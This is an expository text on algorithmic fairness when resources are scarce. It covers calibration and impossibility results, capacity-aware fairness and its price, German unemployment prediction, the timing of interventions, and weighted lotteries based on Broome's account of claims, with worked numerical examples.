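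The hospital can tell those patients that their selection did not depend on a debatable choice. It will find it harder to explain its decision to someone who would have got a place under slightly different weights. Watson-Daniels and colleagues searched for the weights that gave Black patients the most places, and found 95 per cent on chronic conditions and 5 per cent on total cost. The same program can find the weights that give a group the fewest places, so a mixture of reasonable targets is not necessarily fair.

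### Calibration and the conflict between measures

The care-management software passed one common test of fairness. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, it matches what happens on average to the people who receive it. If the score estimates a probability, this means that

P(y = 1 | score = s, group = g) = s

for every score s and every group g, where y is 1 for people who have the predicted property. Of the people with a score of 30 per cent, 30 per cent in each group should turn out to have the condition. The software was close to calibrated for cost, but at any given score Black patients were sicker. Calibration is therefore only as reassuring as the target is suitable.

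Calibration was also central to the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of committing another crime. As Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, recount, critics found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than White defendants. Its defenders replied that Black and White defendants with the same score had similar rates of reoffending. (As in Los Angeles, the records behind both claims may also reflect how closely the police watch each group.)

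Two proofs showed how both could be right. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan considered a calibrated score and asked for two further things: that people who have the predicted property get the same average score in every group, and that people who lack it do too. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions, which Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, write as

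FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, PPV is the share of flagged people who are truly ill, FNR is the share of ill people the predictor misses, and FPR is the share of healthy people it wrongly flags. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, the formula gives them different FPRs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 1,000 | 1,000 |
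| Ill people | 500 | 200 |
| Ill people whom the predictor flags (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged people, if 80% of them are ill | 500 | 200 |
| Healthy people whom the predictor flags | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

The predictor finds the same share of ill people in both groups, and its warnings are equally reliable. But a healthy person in A is four times as likely as one in B to receive a false alarm. More people in A are ill, so the predictor flags more people there. With equally reliable warnings, that means more false alarms in A, spread over fewer healthy people.

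Even if a hospital had 700 free places and could treat everyone it flagged, the false-alarm rates would still be 20 and 5 per cent. They would also be the same if doctors had made the predictions without a computer.

### How much near-equality is worth

Bell and colleagues reply that people who build such systems rarely need exact equality. The false-alarm rates in the example differ by 15 percentage points because the base rates, 50 and 20 per cent, are so far apart. If the base rates were 30 and 20 per cent and everything else stayed the same, the false-alarm rates would be 8.6 and 5 per cent, a 3.6-point difference that many people would accept. A ten-point gap in base rates is realistic. Bell and colleagues cite a gap of about that size between the US high-school graduation rates of White students and those of Black and Brown students. They conclude that many predictors can come close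 to equality on all three measures when base rates differ moderately.

In their tests on five real datasets, a smaller capacity could make near-equality easier to reach, partly because it limits how far the groups' error rates can differ. If the hospital in the table had only 20 places, it could wrongly select at most 4 per cent of the healthy people in A and 2.5 per cent of those in B, and it would miss at least 96 per cent of the ill people in A and 90 per cent of those in B. False-alarm rates could therefore differ by at most 4 points and miss rates by at most 10, whoever the hospital selected. The groups would be nearly equal on these two measures mainly because almost no one who was ill would get a place.

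Whether a gap of 3.6 points is small also depends on whether one compares the rates by difference or by ratio. A healthy person in the group with the higher base rate would still be 1.7 times as likely to receive a false alarm as one in the other group. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) uses ratios for this reason and proves several limits on equality.

One limit comes from the task. Let ε be the error rate outside some group b divided by the error rate inside it, so that ε = 1 means equality. Suppose that even the best possible rule makes errors in group b at a rate of e. Than proves that, for ε of 1 or less,

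overall error rate ≥ ε · e

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 belong to group b. Symptoms in that group are ambiguous, so any rule makes at least 20 errors there, but a good rule makes none among the other 800, for a total of 20. Equal error rates would require at least 80 errors among the 800, raising the total to at least 100. This would harm at least 80 people without helping any of the 200, which is known as levelling down.

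The model also imposes a limit. A predictor that uses only last year's medical bills cannot detect illness in people who never saw a doctor, however many bills its designers collect.

Than also argues that learning from limited data creates disparity even when a perfect rule exists. Small groups do supply fewer examples, which makes their patterns harder to learn. But the theorem offered in support shows only that, for any learning method, there is some task on which the expected ratio is at least one quarter. Since a ratio of 1 means equality, this lower bound does not rule equality out.

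### How fairness tools avoid the cap

The limits Than describes hold at any capacity. Most software for fair machine learning ignores capacity, as Goethals and colleagues complain. A typical tool adjusts a yes-or-no predictor until the groups have, for example, equal selection rates. This may change the total number of people selected. If a tool equalises two groups by selecting 80 people and the hospital has 30 places, someone still has to turn away 50.

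The obvious way to do so is to raise the threshold, the score above which a person is selected. But a predictor that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another. The following example uses invented numbers for two groups of 100 people each.

| Threshold | Selected in A | Selected in B | Places needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

The tool's designers could truthfully report demographic parity at a threshold of 0.5. But members of A are twice as likely as members of B to be selected when there are 30 places, and eight times as likely when there are nine. Goethals and colleagues saw such swings when they applied several standard methods to an income dataset and varied the selection rate.

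The recommended method is to set a separate threshold for each group, choosing the thresholds together so that the total fits the capacity. This is easy for demographic parity. If the hospital has places for 10 per cent of people, it takes the top 10 per cent of each group. Equal opportunity requires the hospital to reach the same share of the people in need in each group, so the hospital needs reliable data on who was ill. Either way, the hospital has to use group membership in its decisions, which may be illegal if the groups are racial.

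### Helping the worst-off group

Mittelstadt and colleagues, who criticised levelling down, proposed setting a maximum level of harm for every group. For example, a hospital might require its screening to miss no more than 20 per cent of cancers in any group. They call this levelling up, because the hospital can comply by testing more people from the groups whose cancers it misses. If the number of tests is fixed, the hospital can test more people from those groups only by testing fewer from others.

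If the hospital fills every place and then keeps moving places to the groups that suffer most, all groups end up with equal harm. Goethals and colleagues proved this result for max-min fairness, and it applies to harm if a group's harm falls whenever the group gets more places.

Suppose a programme has 100 places, all of which go to ill people, and groups A and B each contain 100 ill people. If A gets 60 places and B gets 40, the programme misses 40 per cent of the ill people in A and 60 per cent in B. Moving ten places from A to B makes both figures 50 per cent, and moving any more would leave A worse off than B.

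Some harms increase as more people are selected, as when the police stop innocent people. Harm is then lowest when the police stop nobody. If they must make a minimum number of stops, the same argument applies in reverse and again leads to equal harm.

To help B without taking places from A, the hospital would have to add places. Goethals and colleagues calculate that demographic parity requires extra capacity of at most g · r / (1 − g), where r is the existing capacity as a share of all people and g is the disadvantaged group's share. With places for 10 per cent of people and a disadvantaged group of 40 per cent, the hospital would need extra places for at most 6.7 per cent of people, even if the group had none before. Equal opportunity has no similarly low limit. If the predictor gives the ill people in a group its lowest scores, the hospital might have to admit the whole group to reach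 them.

### When fairness costs most

Earlier studies of what fairness costs often compared a predictor with a fair version that selected a different number of people. Goethals and colleagues hold the number constant, so they measure only the effect of selecting different people. They write the cost as

cost = share of people who lose a place to someone else × average loss per swap

When very few people get places, very few can lose them, which limits the first factor. When nearly everyone gets a place, very few can gain one. Goethals and colleagues therefore describe the cost as typically bell-shaped, peaking near the rate at which the predictor would select people if places were unlimited.

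Their own tests gave less consistent results. They measured the loss of precision, where precision is the share of places that go to people who actually have the property in question. The loss was greatest at low capacities in four of six datasets, at medium capacities in Dutch census data and at high capacities in data on law students.

The difference arises partly because the same loss is a much larger share of the places than of the patients. Suppose a hospital has 100 places for 3,333 patients, and a fairness rule reduces the number of places that go to ill people from 90 to 60. Precision falls by 30 percentage points. But only 60 more decisions are wrong, 30 refusals and 30 admissions, so overall accuracy falls by 1.8 points. A hospital with few places would be unwise to rely on overall accuracy when judging the rule's effect.

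Equal opportunity usually reduced precision less than demographic parity did. In the income data, for example, the average reduction across capacities was 0.9 points for equal opportunity and 2.5 for demographic parity. But when Goethals and colleagues made the data on the disadvantaged group less reliable, the loss of precision under equal opportunity grew much faster.

### When one group has better records

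Bachmat and Livni Navon study this problem, which they call an information gap. A hospital may have long medical histories for one group and hardly any for another. A research funder knows more about established professors than about new ones.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 100 people in need, and a programme has 100 places. In group A, the predictor flags 100 people who each have a 90 per cent chance of being in need. In group B, it cannot distinguish between people, so everyone scores 10 per cent. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and the base rates are equal, so the theorem on conflicting measures does not force a conflict.

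| Rule | Places for A | Places for B | People in need reached in A | People in need reached in B | Total reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most benefit | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Equal opportunity | 10 | 90 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 |

Equal opportunity requires the programme to reach the same share of the people in need in each group. If A gets x places, then 0.9x must equal 0.1(100 − x), so A gets 10 places and B gets 90. B needs more places because each one reaches fewer people in need on average. Max-min fairness, measured by people in need reached, gives the same split.

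Proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' benefits. The product is 90 × 0 = 0 under the rule of most benefit, 9 × 9 = 81 under equal opportunity and 45 × 5 = 225 with an equal split. Starting from equal opportunity, moving one place from B to A raises A's benefit by 10 per cent and lowers B's by only 1.1 per cent, so the product grows. At 50 places each, another move would raise one benefit and lower the other by the same 2 per cent, so the product can't grow further.

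Under the rule of most benefit, the 100 people in need in B have no chance of a place. They are no less ill than those in A, and if their records are thin because they received too little care in the past, the rule adds to that disadvantage. But equal opportunity reaches only nine more people in need in B, and 81 fewer in A. An equal split also loses nine people in A for each one it reaches in B, but it moves fewer places from A to B.

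Better information would remove the conflict between the four rules. If the predictor could also flag 100 people in B at 90 per cent, an equal split of places would reach 45 people in need in each group. That allocation could satisfy all four rules, although 110 people in need would still go without a place.

### Bounded and unbounded prices

In the example, the price of fairness (the best total without a fairness rule divided by the best total with it) is 90 / 18 = 5 for equal opportunity and 90 / 50 = 1.8 for an equal split. The price of equal opportunity can grow without limit as a condition becomes rarer. Suppose the groups are larger but each still contains 100 people in need, and let q be the chance that a place in B reaches one of them. Then

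price of equal opportunity = (0.9 + q) / 2q

price of an equal split = 90 / (45 + 50q)

| Members of each group | q | Price of equal opportunity | Price of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 5 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 45.5 | 1.98 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 450.5 | 1.998 |

With 100,000 members in each group, equal opportunity gives almost every place to group B, and nearly all of those places go to people who do not need one. Allocating places without a fairness rule would still reach less than twice as many people in need as an equal split does, because an equal split gives half the places to the people flagged in group A.

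Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this contrast is general. Equal opportunity and max-min fairness can reduce the total benefit to an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible, while proportional fairness between two groups of equal size always achieves at least half of it, apart from a small allowance for calibration errors. They show that the objective of proportional fairness equals the logarithm of the total benefit minus a penalty for departing from max-min fairness, so the total always counts.

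The guarantee is weaker when the groups differ in size, because the rule gives larger groups more weight. If A made up a tenth of the population, it would receive 10 of the 100 places, and the programme might reach little more than a tenth of the people it could have.

Bachmat and Livni Navon also propose a milder version of equal opportunity, "achievable" equal opportunity. Ordinary equal opportunity counts everyone in need, including people whom the programme could not find even if it gave their group every place. The achievable version counts only the number of people in need whom the programme would reach in each group if that group received all the places, and requires the programme to reach the same fraction of that number in every group.

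In the example, all 100 places would reach 90 people in A or ten in B. An equal split reaches half of each number, 45 in A and five in B, so it satisfies achievable equal opportunity. An equal split does not always do so. If the predictor could flag only 50 people in A, and the other 55 people in need were hidden among the remaining 950, achievable equal opportunity would give A about 35 places and B about 65. That would reach 38 people, compared with 50 under an equal split.

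With m groups, an allocation that satisfies achievable equal opportunity can always help at least 1/m as many people as the best possible allocation. For example, if two groups each received the full 100 places, the programme would use 200 places and reach 90 + 10 = 100 people. No allocation of 100 places can reach more. If each of the 200 places is then kept with probability one half, the programme uses 100 places on average. It reaches an average of half the achievable number in each group, or 50 people in total, which is at least half of the best possible total.

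All these prices depend on what the hospital counts as a benefit. In the care-management study, selecting patients by predicted illness instead of predicted cost reduced the share of costs covered from 10.0 to 6.7 per cent. Calculated like a price of fairness, that is 10.0 / 6.7, or about 1.5. If the benefit is chronic conditions covered, the price is 4.7 / 7.6, or about 0.6, because the change that gave Black patients more places also covered more illness. A hospital that wrongly used costs covered as the benefit would have rejected this improvement because the price looked too high.

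### Placing staff before patients arrive

A hospital system sometimes has to divide its staff between places before it knows how many people in each will need help. Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) study this case in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*. They call an allocation fair if people in need have the same chance of help wherever they live.

The example has two generators and two villages that suffer power cuts. In a given week, village A has a 40 per cent chance of two houses losing power, and village B has a 70 per cent chance of three houses losing power. Otherwise, no house in that village loses power.

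| Generators for A and B | Houses helped on average | Share of need met in A | Share of need met in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2 | 1.4 | 0% | 67% |
| 1 and 1 | 1.1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.8 | 100% | 0% |

Sending both generators to B helps the most houses but never helps anyone in A. If the planners allow a difference of at most 20 percentage points between the villages, they must give each village one generator. Sending both to B would help 1.4 / 1.1, or about 1.27, times as many houses.

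When resources come in whole units, as generators do, the price of fairness can be arbitrarily large. If planners can divide the resources, it is at most 1/α, where α is the largest difference they allow, so a tolerance of 20 percentage points (α = 0.2) limits it to 5. If they require exact equality, it can be arbitrarily large even for divisible resources.

For some common patterns of demand, however, fairness costs nothing. Suppose that demand in each region follows an exponential distribution, in which small numbers of patients are common and large ones increasingly rare. If a region has an average demand of μ and receives v appointments, then

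share of need met = 1 − e^(−v/μ)

chance that one more appointment would be used = e^(−v/μ)

If demand follows an exponential distribution, the chance that an extra appointment is used and the share of need met add up to one in each region. Planners waste the fewest appointments by moving them to wherever an extra one is most likely to be used, until that chance is the same everywhere, so the share of need met is the same everywhere too. If two regions have average demands of 30 and 10 patients and there are 20 appointments, the best division is 15 and 5, which meets 39 per cent of the need in both. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the least wasteful division is also fair for the related Weibull distributions. For power-law distributions, in which very large surges in demand are rare but not negligible, a fair division can leave more appointments unused, but with a fixed number of regions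 it reduces the number used by at most a constant factor.

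## German jobseekers: better prediction or more places

The hospital's care programme had a fixed number of places, so the only decision was who should get them. An agency with money to spend can also choose between improving its predictor and adding places. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) gives a method for comparing these two options and applies it to German unemployment records.

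Employment offices in many countries try to predict which newly unemployed people will stay out of work longest, so that caseworkers can help them early. In Germany, anyone unemployed for over a year counts as long-term unemployed.

### What the predictor could do

The team used records of 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015, drawn from a 2 per cent sample of the German labour market. Their predictor combined many small decision trees and used personal details, work history and the person's last job to estimate how many days that person would stay unemployed. The team trained it on people who lost their jobs in 2010 and 2011 and tested it on people who lost theirs in 2015.

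The usual measure of such a predictor is R², the share of the variation in outcomes that its predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

An R² of 0 means the predictor does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 means it is always right. The German predictor scored 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives.

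Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues measured success by the share of the worst-off jobseekers who get a place, which here means closer attention from a caseworker. About 15 per cent of the unemployment periods lasted more than a year. The approximate results below are for 10,000 new jobseekers, 1,500 of whom are heading for long-term unemployment.

| Places | Share of the 1,500 reached | People reached | People reached per 100 added places |
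|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28% | 420 | 42 |
| 2,500 | 56% | 840 | 28 |
| 4,000 | 75% | 1,125 | 19 |

A perfect predictor would need 1,500 places to reach everyone who would not find work within a year. The actual predictor needs about 4,000 to reach three quarters of them, and by then four in five of the added places go to people who would have found work in that time. The measure doesn't count these misplaced offers, which is reasonable for a short interview but less so for an expensive training course. It also doesn't show whether the people reached then found jobs sooner.

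### The prediction-access ratio

To compare the two ways of spending money, the study uses the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain from a little more capacity / gain from slightly better prediction

Both gains are increases in the share of the worst-off who are reached. A ratio of 2 means that one more percentage point of capacity raises this share twice as much as 0.01 more R².

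The mathematical part of the study assumes that outcomes follow a bell curve, and that prediction errors follow another and do not depend on the prediction. Let c be capacity as a share of everyone, and b the target group's share. Then

share reached = P(a person is selected and belongs to the target group) / b

In this model, the correlation between predictions and outcomes is √R², so c, b and R² are enough to calculate the share. Let z_c and z_b be the points on a standard bell curve with shares c and b below them, and let Φ(x) be the share below x. The two gains are

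gain per unit of capacity = (1/b) · Φ((z_b − √R² · z_c) / √(1 − R²))

gain per unit of R² = d / (2b · √R²)

where d is the height of the joint bell curve of predictions and outcomes at the two cut-offs.

If capacity and the target group are both 20 per cent and R² is 0.25, both cut-offs are −0.842 and the correlation is 0.5. The programme reaches 43.6 per cent of the target group, compared with 20 per cent under random selection. The gain from capacity is 5 × Φ(−0.486) = 1.57. Since d is 0.115, the gain from prediction is 0.115 / 0.2 = 0.57. The ratio of the capacity gain to the prediction gain is about 2.7.

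The result is similar for larger changes. Doubling capacity to 40 per cent would raise the share reached to 69 per cent, while raising R² from 0.25 to 0.45 would raise it only to 54 per cent.

### When prediction pays

According to one theorem in the study, better prediction helps most when the predictor explains almost nothing. The same is true when it explains almost everything, provided there are exactly as many places as people in the target group. In both cases the prediction-access ratio falls to zero. The next table shows this for 10,000 people, a target group of 2,000 and 2,000 places.

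| R² now | People reached now | Extra reached with 0.01 more R² | Extra reached with 100 more places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 81 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 872 | 11 | 31 |
| 0.99 | 1,888 | 112 | 41 |

The first 0.01 of R² is so valuable because it raises the correlation from 0 to 0.1, while going from 0.25 to 0.26 raises it only from 0.50 to 0.51. When prediction is nearly perfect, the remaining errors mostly involve people placed just on the wrong side of the cut-off, so a small improvement corrects many of them.

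Under the other theorem, the ratio becomes very large when the predictor has some skill and a programme has far fewer places than there are people in the target group. Nearly everyone at the top of the ranking then belongs to the target group, so improving the ranking would correct few mistakes, while almost every new place would go to someone who needs it.

The study also proves that the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3 and 50 per cent of everyone, and there are no more places than people in that group. Most existing systems fall in or near these ranges.

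The German records mostly agreed with the theory, although real unemployment does not follow a bell curve. With the actual predictor, increasing capacity by ten percentage points usually helped more than raising R² by 0.1, especially when there were few places. With random selection, improving prediction helped more than adding places once capacity reached about 10 per cent.

The capacity figures are more reliable than the prediction figures, because the team only had to move the cut-off to calculate them. To imitate a better predictor, they moved every prediction about 6 per cent of the way towards the true outcome, whereas a real improvement would help with some people more than others. They also compared the predictor with a simple decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. The tree's R² was about 0.05 lower, and it reached between 1 and 8 percentage points fewer of the worst-off.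 An office could make up that difference by adding places, and caseworkers could explain the tree to the people it turned down.

### What each improvement costs

A ratio above 1 does not by itself favour more places, because a point of capacity and 0.01 of R² may cost very different amounts. An agency should add places when

cost of the extra capacity / cost of the better prediction < prediction-access ratio

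In the worked case, the ratio was 2.7. Suppose 100 more places cost €200,000 and each 0.01 of R² costs €50,000. The cost ratio is then 4, which is above 2.7, so the advice reverses. Spending €200,000 would reach 31 more people if it went to places and about 45 if it went to prediction. The timing of the costs matters too, because an office pays for caseworkers every year but may pay for linking two databases only once.

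*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to cash payments in Ethiopia, using a survey of 4,694 households. In its simulation, a programme can either pay more households $100 each or survey more households at $13 each to find out who is poor, with both amounts adjusted for local prices. A small increase in the share of households paid reached far more poor households than the same increase in the share surveyed, but it cost almost eight times as much. For a typical programme that surveyed 20 per cent of households and paid 5 per cent, the greater reach and the higher cost balanced out, and the best plan was to expand both together.

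That advice changed when the team changed the measure of success. Counting the poor households reached gives equal credit for everyone below the poverty line, but economists often use a measure that gives more credit for helping the very poor. In the version used here, giving $100 to a household living on $500 a year counts about seven times as much as giving it to one living on $1,000. Finding the poorest households matters more under this measure, so the programme should spend much of its initial funds on surveys.

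The same paper also examined which records on German jobseekers were worth collecting. A person's past dealings with the employment agency provided most of the benefit, and other kinds of data added little. If each kind of data costs as much as adding five points of capacity, which the researchers assumed for illustration, the office should obtain the most informative records first and then add places.

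### Waiting for better predictions

An office can also improve its predictions by waiting a few months to learn more about each jobseeker, but by then some may already have suffered the harm it hoped to prevent.

Suppose a school has ten places in a support programme. Ten of its hundred students have a 50 per cent chance of dropping out each term, and the other ninety have a 5 per cent chance. A rough prediction made now finds five of the ten high-risk students. If the school waits two terms, only 2.5 of them will still be enrolled on average, so even a perfect prediction would find fewer on average than the rough one does now.

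Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, study a general version of this problem. Each person has a fixed chance p of failing in every period, and people who fail can no longer be helped. The planner sees a warning sign from some people in each period, more often from those at higher risk, and gives places to the people with the most warnings. If help always works, helping someone in period t out of T prevents a failure with probability

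1 − (1 − p)^(T − t)

For someone with p = 0.2 and a horizon of ten periods, this is 87 per cent in period 1 but only 59 per cent in period 6.

Shirali and colleagues found that the ranking can get worse even as the estimate for each person gets better. The people at highest risk are the easiest to identify, and they leave first. Those who remain are more alike, so they are harder to rank. Acting early is therefore more favourable when risks differ widely. A large budget also favours acting early, because an agency with many places has less need to pick people precisely. The same pattern appeared when the researchers based the risks on American school records with a dropout rate of about 7 per cent and let the planner spread the places over time.

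They also proved that waiting cannot help after a certain date, which they describe as rarely much later than halfway through. That description fits only long horizons. With places for a tenth of the population, their formula puts the date at least 1.5 × (2 ln 10 + 1) ≈ 8.4 periods after the midpoint. The theorem therefore rules nothing out when the horizon is about 17 periods or shorter, as it would be for a school with eight terms.

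The best date also depends on how risk is spread across the population, which the planner does not know at the start. In *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) studied how much a planner can learn about this spread by watching. In the simplest version of their model, one period of warnings reveals only the average risk, so a population where everyone has a 10 per cent risk looks the same as one where half have 20 per cent and half have none. Each further period reveals two more averages. If p is a person's risk, the second period gives the averages of p² and p³, and the third gives those of p⁴ and p⁵. Observing more people for the same length of time does not reveal the rest.

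The researchers tested 30 simulated cases with different risks, horizons and budgets. The table shows the number of cases in which the observations were enough to identify the best date for giving out the places.

| Periods observed | Best date settled | Best remaining date settled | Of these, act now | Of these, wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 18 | 14 | 4 |
| 4 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 1 |

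In most cases where the observations were enough to identify the best date, that date had already passed. A school could use what it learned for next year's students but not for the ones it had observed.

However, these results do not support always acting at once. When AlHamidi and colleagues tested that policy on simulated groups of 1,000 people, it lost about 15 per cent or more of the achievable benefit in the worst tenth of runs. Several methods that estimated the risks from two periods of data did better on average. Not knowing the best date may also reduce the benefit only slightly. In the pairs of populations that looked identical after two periods but had different best dates, the unavoidable loss was typically about 1.4 per cent.

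### Whether the number of places is a choice

If an agency can buy more places, then it or its funder is responsible for some of the shortage. Much of the research on fairness leaves this out. For example, Bachmat and Livni Navon calculate the price of fairness by comparing ways of filling a fixed number of places. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025) argues that fairness attracts engineers partly because it lets them set aside the institution around an algorithm and solve a tidy technical problem. Narayanan calls making an algorithm fair "a bandage for a bandage" if the algorithm itself distracts from a failing institution.

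The political scientist Virginia Eubanks is harsher about coordinated entry, the kind of system that ranks homeless people for housing in Los Angeles. *A machinery for producing rationalisations* (Carrigan, 2019) quotes a passage in which she attributes homelessness to policy decisions and middle-class apathy, and calls coordinated entry "a machine for producing rationalization". On this view, a careful ranking makes it easier to accept that most people on the list will get nothing.

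In the earlier example with three thresholds, the ratio between the groups' selection rates grew as the number of places fell. Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, found the same pattern in a simulation of two equally large groups, one with somewhat higher average risk. With an accurate score, members of the higher-risk group are 1.5 times as likely to get a place when half the population can have one, and 2.8 times as likely when only 5 per cent can, but the gap between the two rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 5. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, warn that policymakers may accept a ranking because the gap in points looks small, although the people affected may experience it differently.

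Moon and colleagues also found that a less accurate score produces a smaller ratio, because its errors give some places to the lower-risk group. This is not a good reason to use a less accurate score. In the American breast cancer records they tested, Black patients had the higher predicted risk of dying, so if there were places for 5 per cent of patients, 8.8 per cent of Black patients and 4.5 per cent of White patients would get one. A less accurate score would narrow that gap by passing over Black patients at high risk. The recommendation that agencies report the ratio between groups at several levels of capacity is more useful, because the people who set the budget could then see how a cut would change the ratio.

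The main objection to calling scarcity a choice is that the money for more places has to be taken from other uses. In the German example, going from 2,500 places to 4,000 reaches 285 more people heading for long-term unemployment, but the same caseworkers might have achieved more by spending longer with the 840 already reached. An agency can also create places by giving each person less. In the Ethiopian simulation with survey coverage held at 20 per cent, a programme with little money did best by making large payments to few households, while one with more money did best by making smaller payments to many. A higher budget would ease these trade-offs but leave the government with less for schools or hospitals.

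This objection shows that a low number of places can be a reasonable choice, but it is still a choice. A legislature that funds 1,000 places instead of 2,500 has decided that 420 people matter less than whatever else the money buys. That decision may be right, but the legislature owes those people a reason, and no fairness test of the ranking can provide one.

Donor organs are a harder case, because a hospital cannot get more hearts by raising its budget. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) lists organs among the goods that most societies have decided not to sell. Iran does have a market in kidneys, but hearts come only from people who have died, and no price would produce enough of them. It is also hard to make better use of the available organs. Das points out that transplanting patients earlier, while they are less sick, might give better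 results overall, but hospitals commonly put the sickest first because people would otherwise fear being abandoned.

Most of the scarce things in the earlier cases are harder to increase than caseworkers' time but easier to increase than donor hearts. Anthropic relaxed its limits within a day of announcing new computing capacity. A city that decides to end its housing shortage must build for years, and until the homes are ready, someone has to decide who gets the existing ones.

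## A proposal to allocate by weighted lottery

A jobseeker who just misses the cutoff gets nothing, even if their score is almost the same as that of the person ranked just above them. The philosopher John Broome argued in "Fairness" (1990) that this can be unfair, and that a lottery that gives people with stronger claims better chances can be fairer. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue that institutions should hold such lotteries when they use predictive models to allocate scarce resources.

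### Claims, benefits and rights

Broome calls a reason for giving a person something a claim if it is a duty owed to that person. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, gives the example of someone who needs an onion to cook dinner. A neighbour they have helped in the past may owe them an onion, but hardly anyone else does. An onion from a stranger would do just as much good, so a benefit does not always create a claim. Claims can come from need, merit, gratitude or property, and Broome does not try to list every source.

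In Broome's view, one person's larger benefit does not cancel another person's claim. If a hospital gives its only kidney to the patient who would gain most, the patient who goes without still had a claim to it on this view, whereas a utilitarian would consider the matter settled.

Broome's theory of fairness is only about how people are treated relative to each other. It requires that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength", so people with equal claims should get equal treatment. Broome also thinks that claims ought to be met, but he treats this as a separate moral requirement. A right, in the strict sense, is different because it determines what others must do, regardless of how anyone else fares.

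This separation implies, oddly, that if two patients have equal claims to one kidney, the only perfectly fair thing the hospital can do is give it to neither, much as cancelling the clinic's programme would end envy. Broome does not recommend this, because saving a life can do enough good to outweigh the unfairness. If one patient is going to get the kidney, tossing a coin is fairer than picking someone, because it gives both patients the same chance.

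Broome calls such a chance "a sort of surrogate satisfaction", which Jain and colleagues take to mean the next best thing to receiving the good itself. Piller argues against such interpretations. Dividing a cake between two people leaves nothing over, but giving each a 50 per cent chance of a kidney leaves a whole kidney that one of them will still receive. For Piller, a coin toss partly meets the demand for equal treatment but meets no part of the loser's claim to a kidney, which is as strong after the toss as before. Broome's wording leaves some room for both readings, because the essay adds that a lottery helps only if a chance counts as surrogate satisfaction of the person's claim.

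Broome extends the argument to claims that are nearly equal. If fairness requires giving two people the same chance when their claims are equal, it would be strange for one to lose all chance as soon as their claim became slightly weaker. A lottery weighted by the strength of claims avoids this sudden drop.

### Drawing the winners in rounds

Jain and colleagues give each person's claim a strength between 0 and 1 and set two conditions for a fair lottery:

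- A person with a stronger claim has a better chance than a person with a weaker one.
- Everyone whose claim is above zero has some chance.

A fixed ranking breaks both conditions, because everyone below the cut-off has no chance at all, whether their claim is strong or weak. An equal lottery gives everyone a chance, but that chance is the same however strong their claim is.

The proposed procedure fills one place per round. In each round,

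chance of being drawn = person's claim / total claims of everyone still in the draw

The winner then leaves the draw, and the next round uses the total of the remaining claims. Suppose three people have claims of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The total is 2.0, so their chances of winning a single place are 45, 30 and 25 per cent. If there are two places and the person with the strongest claim wins the first, the other two have chances of 55 and 45 per cent in the second round. The third column of the table combines all the possible orders.

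| Claim | Chance with one place | Chance with two places, drawn in rounds | Chance with two places, exactly proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 65% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 56% | 50% |

With two places, drawing in rounds helps people with weaker claims, because whoever wins the first place can't compete for the second. To make the chances exactly proportional, an institution could instead draw the one person who goes without, with chances of 10, 40 and 50 per cent from the strongest claim to the weakest. Both methods meet the two conditions, and Broome did not mean "proportion" to be taken too precisely. But the choice of method changes the strongest claimant's chance of a place by 11 percentage points.

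If two institutions each have one place and hold separate draws among the same three people, the person with the weakest claim has a 56 per cent chance (0.75 × 0.75) of losing both. If both institutions instead followed the same ranking, the person with a claim of 0.9 would get both places and the other two would always get nothing. On average, the lotteries leave 1.36 of the three people with nothing, compared with two under the ranking.

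The lotteries spread the same two places over more people, which is possible only if one person can receive more than one place, as with interviews or grants. If each person could use only one, anyone who won both would give one up, and exactly one person would go without under either rule.

### One model used by many institutions

A wrong score does more damage when many institutions rely on it. Jain and colleagues cite a report that more than 60 per cent of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, use hiring tools from one vendor, HireVue. If employers also use the same underlying model, they may all refuse an applicant whom it underrates. Jain and colleagues measure this with the systemic exclusion rate, the share of people whom every institution refuses.

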